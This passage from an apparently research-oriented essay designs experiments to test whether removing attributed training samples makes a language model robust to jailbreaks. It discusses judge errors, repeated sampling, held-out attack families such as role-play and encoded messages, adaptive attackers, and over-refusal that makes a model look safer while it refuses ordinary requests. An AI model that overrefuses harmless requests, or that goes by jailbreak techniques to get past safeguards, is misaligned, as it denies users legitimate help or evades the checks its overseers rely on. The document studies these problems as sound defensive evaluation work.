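Based on the human labels, the judge flags about 98% of harmful outputs (t) and wrongly flags about 37% of harmless ones (f). If a removal halved the true rate of harmful outputs from 30% to 15%, the reported rate would fall only from 55% to 46%, because the judge's errors hide much of the improvement.

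Judge errors can also produce an apparent improvement when the model is no safer. If the deletions make the shop assistant's refusals blunter, the judge may classify more of them correctly. If f falls from 0.37 to 0.10 while the true compliance rate stays at 30%, the reported rate will fall from 55% to 36%.

The score also depends on whether the judge labels refusals or harmful answers. If a customer uses role-play to ask for the code, the assistant might tell a story about an elf and never mention the code. A judge that checks for refusal will count this as a successful attack, while one that checks for harm should not. Removing training samples could therefore improve one score and leave the other unchanged.

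People also find it hard to tell refusals from harmless compliance. In one set of 1,200 responses, one human reader classified 322 as harmless compliance and the other only 114. When they disagreed over which of the two a response was, the same reader nearly always chose refusal.

The seed study's main finding holds despite judge errors. Under human labels for four of the models, models that shared a base model still had more similar weaknesses than models from different pretraining runs.

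### One attempt or a hundred

Many studies count an attack as successful if it works at least once in several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose removing the samples cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 4% to 2%. The attack success rate falls by half if the developer allows one attempt, but only from 98% to 87% if they allow 100. A comparison of the model before and after removal is therefore fair only if both versions get the same number of attempts. Both also need the same temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.

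Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they sampled one answer per request, the attack success rate was 0% under all three judges. It rose to 100%, 80% and 50%, depending on the judge, when they sampled 100 answers per request at a common default temperature. The researchers read these answers informally and estimated a rate of about 42%. A developer who tested one answer per request before removing training samples and many afterwards could easily mistake the effect of extra sampling for damage caused by the removal.

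Changing the number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, another open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request did better than nested fiction, by 64% to 32%. The researchers then allowed each attack up to five answers per request, which gave the rewriting attack fewer attempts and nested fiction more. Under that limit, nested fiction did better, by 66% to 16%. The limit also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

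More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as harmful, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one successful jailbreak for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every answer is safe. Removing the training samples could therefore eliminate every harmful answer and still leave a high reported success rate.

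Nguyen and colleagues studied only 50 requests and three small models, did not repeat the full experiment, and did not claim statistical significance. Their exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but their experiments show that differences in scoring can be larger than most effects found in removal studies.

### Models that look safer because they do less

A removal can lower the attack success rate by making the model less useful. The language-model judge used by Nguyen and colleagues follows a published scoring method called StrongREJECT. It gives a refusal a score of zero. Any other answer gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and the final score is

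(s + c − 2) / 8.

The researchers count a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. An answer with two marks of 4 scores 0.75 and counts, while one with two marks of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not. If a removal makes the model's writing slightly vaguer, many attacks could become failures even if the model refuses no more often than before. The attack success rate would fall, but the model's answers to ordinary questions would also get worse.

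A judge that looks only for refusals may instead make a damaged model look less safe, because gibberish contains no refusal. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by using simple rules to exclude incoherent responses before calculating their rates.

Over-refusal is harder to detect with jailbreak tests because it can look like protection against every kind of attack. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues pushed one model's activations towards refusal by the same amount for every prompt. The strongest push cut the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 48% to 21%. A gentler push reduced the rate less and hardly changed the model's relative vulnerability to different prompts.

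Removing the samples could have a similar effect if it made the shop's assistant more likely to refuse requests in general. Role-play, encoded messages and other attacks would then succeed less often, including attacks the developer had held back for testing. But the assistant might also refuse to help customers who ask why their own discount code doesn't work.

Testing the assistant on harmless requests would reveal this problem, but these tests are noisy too. Chang and colleagues trained twelve models on the same data, using different pretraining seeds and post-training orders. The share of harmless prompts the models answered ranged from 57% to 74%, while their non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts ranged only from 46% to 51%. The four models that answered the fewest harmless prompts shared a base model, and even their shares ranged from 57% to 64%. If the shop's assistant refused a few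 more harmless requests after one retraining, the developer couldn't be sure the deletion was the cause.

Over-refusal probably doesn't explain the advantage Xiao and Aranguri found for targeted deletion, because their model was almost as likely to refuse harmless requests after random deletion as after targeted deletion. Pan and colleagues report no tests of capability or over-refusal, so some of their large improvement on XSTest could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

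## What test would show real robustness?

A laboratory could use existing methods to trace harmful outputs to training samples, remove those samples, retrain the model and test it on jailbreak prompts from a different attack generator. Most of the effort would go into retraining the model enough times, and with the right controls, to rule out chance, scoring errors and the effect of retraining itself as explanations for a fall in successful jailbreaks.

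### The models to train

The laboratory would start from one base model and one fine-tuning dataset, and train the model in several ways, called arms.

| Arm | What happens to K samples | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | Nothing | Gives the starting attack success rate |
| Matched random removal | Delete similar samples at random | Measures the effect of retraining on less data |
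| Classifier removal | Delete the samples a harm classifier ranks highest | Tests whether attribution improves on reading the data |
| Influence removal | Delete the samples with the highest influence scores | Tests the removal loop |
| Rewriting | Keep the instructions from influence removal but replace the answers with refusals | Tests whether deletion is the weak step |

The rewriting arm needs its own control, in which the laboratory rewrites random samples. For random removal, "similar" samples should come from the same source dataset, have roughly the same length and include the same share of harmful requests.

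Deleting samples would normally shorten training. Luo and colleagues treat deletion as giving a sample zero weight in the training loss. If the laboratory does the same, the deleted samples can keep their places in the training order without contributing to the loss, and every arm takes the same number of steps.

The laboratory should also choose K before training anything. Suppose retraining noise has a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the laboratory tries three removal sizes that have no effect. The best of the three will look about 2.5 points safer on average, so reporting only that one would present noise as an effect. Chang and colleagues set a useful example by deciding on their predictions, and how they would interpret the results, before each experiment.

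Each arm needs at least three training runs, each with the samples in a different order, and all the arms should use the same orders. The random-removal arm should also delete a new random set of samples in each run.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on the test. One compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The other includes a known change that the test should detect. Here, the laboratory could add a batch of training samples that weakens refusal against every attack family, then delete only that batch. If the test doesn't detect the resulting improvement, it wouldn't detect one from removing the samples behind an actual harmful output either.

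### Splitting the attacks and the requests

The laboratory next sorts its attack generators into families, such as role-play, optimised strings, prompts revised by another model, and encoded messages. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, grouped 19 attacks by similarity and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries. The number of queries matters because, in their tests, Vicuna answered 58% of plain harmful requests at least once in five queries and 98% at least once in 80, without any jailbreak.

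An attack family that never succeeds can't supply guide prompts, and it would be useless as a test attack because its success rate couldn't fall. Three well-known persona attacks never worked on GPT-4o in Luo and Han's tests, so a laboratory testing that model would have to leave them out.

The laboratory should split the requests by harm topic as well. If the guide prompts ask the shop's assistant for the discount code, some test prompts should ask for the date of an unannounced sale. Testing familiar and new topics within each attack family would show whether a poor result comes from the new topic or the new kind of attack.

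For the main test, the laboratory uses guide prompts from every family but one, tests the retrained model on the family it left out, and repeats this until it has left out each family once. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested its detector this way. It kept the left-out family out of both the training and validation data, so that family couldn't affect the detector's settings. A removal experiment also needs to choose its settings, such as the damping constant and the layers used for scoring, without using the left-out family.

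Tests on known attacks can be badly misleading, as an example from network security shows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained several network intrusion detectors, then tested them on later traffic. One detector, XGBoost, caught 99.8% of attacks from families it had trained on, but an average of 37.2% from families left out of training. For a small neural network, the figures were 96.2% and 18.2%.

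### The generator matrix

The results fit in a matrix. Each cell would hold the difference in attack success between random removal and influence removal, in percentage points.

| Source of guide prompts | Test: role-play | Test: optimised strings | Test: model-revised prompts | Test: encoded messages | Test: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | | | | | |
| Optimised strings | | | | | |
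| Model-revised prompts | | | | | |
| Encoded messages | | | | | |
| All families except the one tested | | | | | |

In the first four rows, the diagonal from the top left contains tests on the same family that supplied the guide prompts. High values there and low values elsewhere would mean that each removal worked mainly against its own generator, as deleting chat a did in the two-generator example. In that case, a developer who tested only the diagonal would see four successful defences and miss the failures against other families.

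High values across a row would identify a family that makes a good guide. High values down a column may only mean that that family's attacks barely worked to begin with, so any improvement stops them. The last row matters most, because a real developer would use every attack they knew about and then face one they didn't. Each cell in that row comes from a different model. For the last column, the guide would include all four families, in English.

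A defence can be trained on one family of attacks without overfitting to it. The defence in *AttentionSwitch*, which deletes no data, rejected 98.32% of attacks after training on handwritten jailbreaks alone and 97.18% after training on optimised strings alone, slightly more than after training on a mixture. But each figure is an average over the test attacks, so the rejection rate could still be low for one type of attack.

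The laboratory can fill each cell by sending the same saved prompts to every model, which tests whether the old prompts still work, or by running the generator again on each retrained model, which tests whether the old generator still works. The second test is harder if the generator adapts its prompts to the model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) draws a similar distinction between safeguards that fail on the same prompt and those that fail on the same harmful request.

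A generator's results can vary between runs on the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated one attack on an unprotected model and found that success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The attack worked on 74% of requests, so at that correlation about one request in seven would switch between success and failure with no change to the model. The laboratory should therefore run each generator more than once on every model, including those with no training samples removed.

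### Other languages

Translated jailbreaks belong in the matrix because most safety data is in English. If deleting samples stops the shop's assistant from leaking the code in English but not in Turkish, the deletions may have changed little more than its responses to certain English phrases.

Each language needs its own baseline. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025), one attack made GPT-4o give unsafe answers to 15% of requests in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. The same attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but worked 44% of the time in Turkish. These models are now old, but a laboratory that tested in English before removing the samples and in Turkish afterwards could still mistake a difference between languages for an effect of the removal.

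The judge also has to work in every language. Atil and colleagues checked theirs by having native speakers label 100 answers per language, but they hadn't found a Swahili speaker. Their early experiments suggested that translating answers into English made the judge less accurate.

### The transfer ratio

A developer will want to know how much of the improvement on the guide prompts carries over to the held-out ones. For any set of prompts P, let

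Δ(P) = A(D without R, P) − A(D without S(G), P).

This is the fall in attack success beyond the random-removal control. The success rate with no removal cancels out, because both falls start from it. The transfer ratio is then

T = Δ(H) / Δ(G).

The laboratory must calculate Δ(G) from fresh answers to the guide prompts, because it kept only prompts whose original answers were harmful.

Suppose the shop's developer guides the removal with role-play and holds out encoded messages:

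| Prompts | No removal | Random removal | Influence removal | Fall beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide prompts, fresh answers | 70% | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| Held-out encoded messages | 50% | 48% | 39% | 9 points |

The ratio is 9/30, or 0.30. For every ten points of protection against role-play, the developer gained three points against encoded messages.

The ratio can be low even when the attacks have many causes in common. In the earlier example where the bad chats added 2 to the log-odds of both attacks, deleting them cut role-play leaks from 73% to 27% but encoded leaks only from 98% to 88%. If random removal did nothing, the ratio would be about 0.22, even though the deletion lowered both log-odds by the same amount. When the starting rates differ this much, the laboratory should also calculate the ratio using log-odds.

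The ratio is unstable when Δ(G) is small. With 400 separate prompts for each figure in the table, each fall has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.06 to 0.54. If the falls were 4 and 1.2 points, the ratio would still be 0.30, but lowering or raising the 4-point fall by one standard error would change the ratio to 2.4 or 0.16, respectively.

The laboratory could decide in advance to report the ratio only if Δ(G) is positive and at least four times its standard error. It should always report the two falls as well, because rises of 30 and 9 points would also give a ratio of 0.30.

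### How many prompts?

Suppose the laboratory wants to detect a fall in attack success from 50% to 40%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). With different prompts for each arm and one answer per prompt, the number of prompts per arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, n is about 387. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes this kind of calculation.

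The laboratory can reduce this number by sending the same prompts to both models and comparing the results prompt by prompt, which removes much of the variation caused by some jailbreaks being stronger than others. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score from the judge across ten answers.

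Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two effects in one formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here K is the number of answers per prompt, not the number of deleted samples. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and each σ² measures how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary.

The table applies this formula to a fall from 50% to 40%. It assumes that prompts' true success rates have a variance of 0.12 in each model and a correlation of 0.8 between models. Both numbers are invented, and the laboratory should replace them with estimates from a pilot experiment.

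| Answers per prompt | Prompts per arm, different prompts | Prompts in total, same prompts for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 234 |
| 5 | 228 | 77 |
| 10 | 208 | 58 |
| 20 | 199 | 48 |

(The first figure is 385 instead of 387 because Miller's formula estimates the variance slightly differently.)

Pairing and repeated sampling greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, but 58 prompts would hardly cover all the topics and styles within an attack family. The laboratory would do better to keep several hundred and use the extra precision to detect smaller drops. It also shouldn't lower the temperature to make the answers more consistent. Miller gives an example where this triples the variation between questions, which repeated sampling cannot remove.

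These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Putting 39 requests into ten templates each gives the laboratory 390 prompts, but a request that succeeds in one template is more likely to succeed in others. With a correlation of 0.2 between prompts that share a request, the 390 prompts provide about as much information as 139 independent ones. Translations of the same prompt cause the same problem. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

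More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. If retraining noise has a standard deviation of three points, a test with one run per arm can't detect a ten-point fall with 80% power, but a test with three runs per arm can.

The matrix's 25 cells also create many chances for a false alarm. If the removals do nothing and the cells are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level. Holm's method, available in the library *evalci*, sets a stricter threshold for the most significant result and gradually relaxes it for the others. With 25 cells, the first threshold is 0.2%, and keeping the same power at that threshold takes about twice as many prompts. It is simpler to name one main result in advance, such as the average of the four attack families in the last row, and treat the individual cells as exploratory.

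### An attacker who knows about the removal

Testing on a left-out family of jailbreak prompts measures robustness to attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence, but real attackers can adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%.

The laboratory should give its attackers a description of the removal method and the guide families, and set limits on their time and queries. The attackers should work under the same limits on the random-removal models, without knowing which model is which. If they break both kinds of model, the laboratory can still compare how many queries each took. A tenfold increase in the queries needed to get the discount code would be a real improvement for the shop, even though the code still leaks.

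A robustness test needs more than one kind of adaptive attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard classifier cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Side effects and scoring

The laboratory also needs to test whether removal makes the model less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold of their fine-tuned filter so that it refused as many requests as the original system, which made the comparison of attack success fairer. A retrained model has no such threshold, so the laboratory has to set limits on how much usefulness it will give up and how many more harmless requests it will let the model refuse.

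A test with too few prompts can miss a large increase in refusals, so finding no significant increase doesn't show that the increase is small. Suppose the laboratory will accept an increase of up to three percentage points. If both models truly refuse 9% of harmless requests, the laboratory needs about 1,125 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase with a one-sided 5% test. A test of this size is feasible, since Chang and colleagues' test set contained 1,774 harmless prompts.

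Judges make mistakes, and removing training samples can change which mistakes they make, so the laboratory should use one judge that looks for refusals and another that looks for harmful content. People should then check answers from every arm. In Chang and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it, and settled their disagreements before seeing the judge's labels. They agreed only moderately on refusals (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so one human reader would not be enough.

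### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Influence removal does no better than random removal on fresh answers to the guide prompts | The scores missed the causes, or deleting the samples was too weak; there is no improvement to transfer |
| Attack success falls on the guide families but not on those left out | The defence has overfitted to the known generators |
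| Attack success falls on every family, and refusals of harmless requests rise | The model may simply refuse more |
| Attack success falls equally after random and influence removal | Retraining or the smaller dataset explains the fall |
| Classifier removal works as well as influence removal | Removal may help, but attribution adds nothing |
| Rewriting works better than random rewriting, but deletion fails | The scores found useful places to intervene, but deletion was too weak |
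| Attack success falls in English but not in other languages | The protection depends on the language or wording |
| Attack success falls on families left out, but adaptive attackers need no more effort | The removal protects against existing attacks but not against determined attackers |
| The two judges disagree about whether attack success fell | Human labels have to decide |
| Attack success falls on families left out, adaptive attackers need more effort, and side effects stay within the limits | The removal has made the model harder to misuse |

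Even the last result would apply only to the model, data and attacks tested. The laboratory would need to repeat the experiment with another model before recommending removal as a general defence.

### The cost, and cheaper alternatives

The main test needs 12 versions of the training data. Four use no removal, random removal, classifier removal and random rewriting. The other eight are one influence removal and one rewriting for each of the four families left out. With three runs each, that makes 36 training runs. Completing the matrix would take five more influence removals, or 15 more runs. These counts assume one random-removal control can be used for every guide set.

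The laboratory can reuse the same base model for each run when it removes fine-tuning data, but it would have to train a new model from scratch when it removes pretraining data. Training a seven-billion-parameter model 36 times, at 15,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 540,000 GPU-hours, so few laboratories could run the full test.

A first step that requires no retraining is to compare the influence scores from different guide families. If K is 2.5% of the data, the top K samples for role-play and for encoded messages would overlap by about 2.5% by chance. An overlap close to that would be a reason to expect little transfer. But a large overlap wouldn't prove that deletion works, because influence scores have often failed to predict what deleting samples does.

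Small models also save money, and Chang and colleagues have released theirs, along with the judge's labels for each prompt. A laboratory could use them to estimate noise and perhaps as its control without removal, after repeating a few runs to check that its own training gives similar results. But a failure on a small model wouldn't rule out success on a larger one. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that influence scores depend less on shared wording in larger models, so removal might transfer better in those models, although they are the most expensive to test.

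The laboratory could begin with nine fine-tuning runs, three each with no removal, random removal and influence removal guided by one attack family. If attack success doesn't fall on fresh answers to the guide prompts, it can stop. If attack success does fall, the laboratory can use the same models to fill a whole row of the matrix without further training, then use that row to decide whether to run the rest of the main test. The rest would take 30 more runs because it can reuse only the six runs without influence removal.
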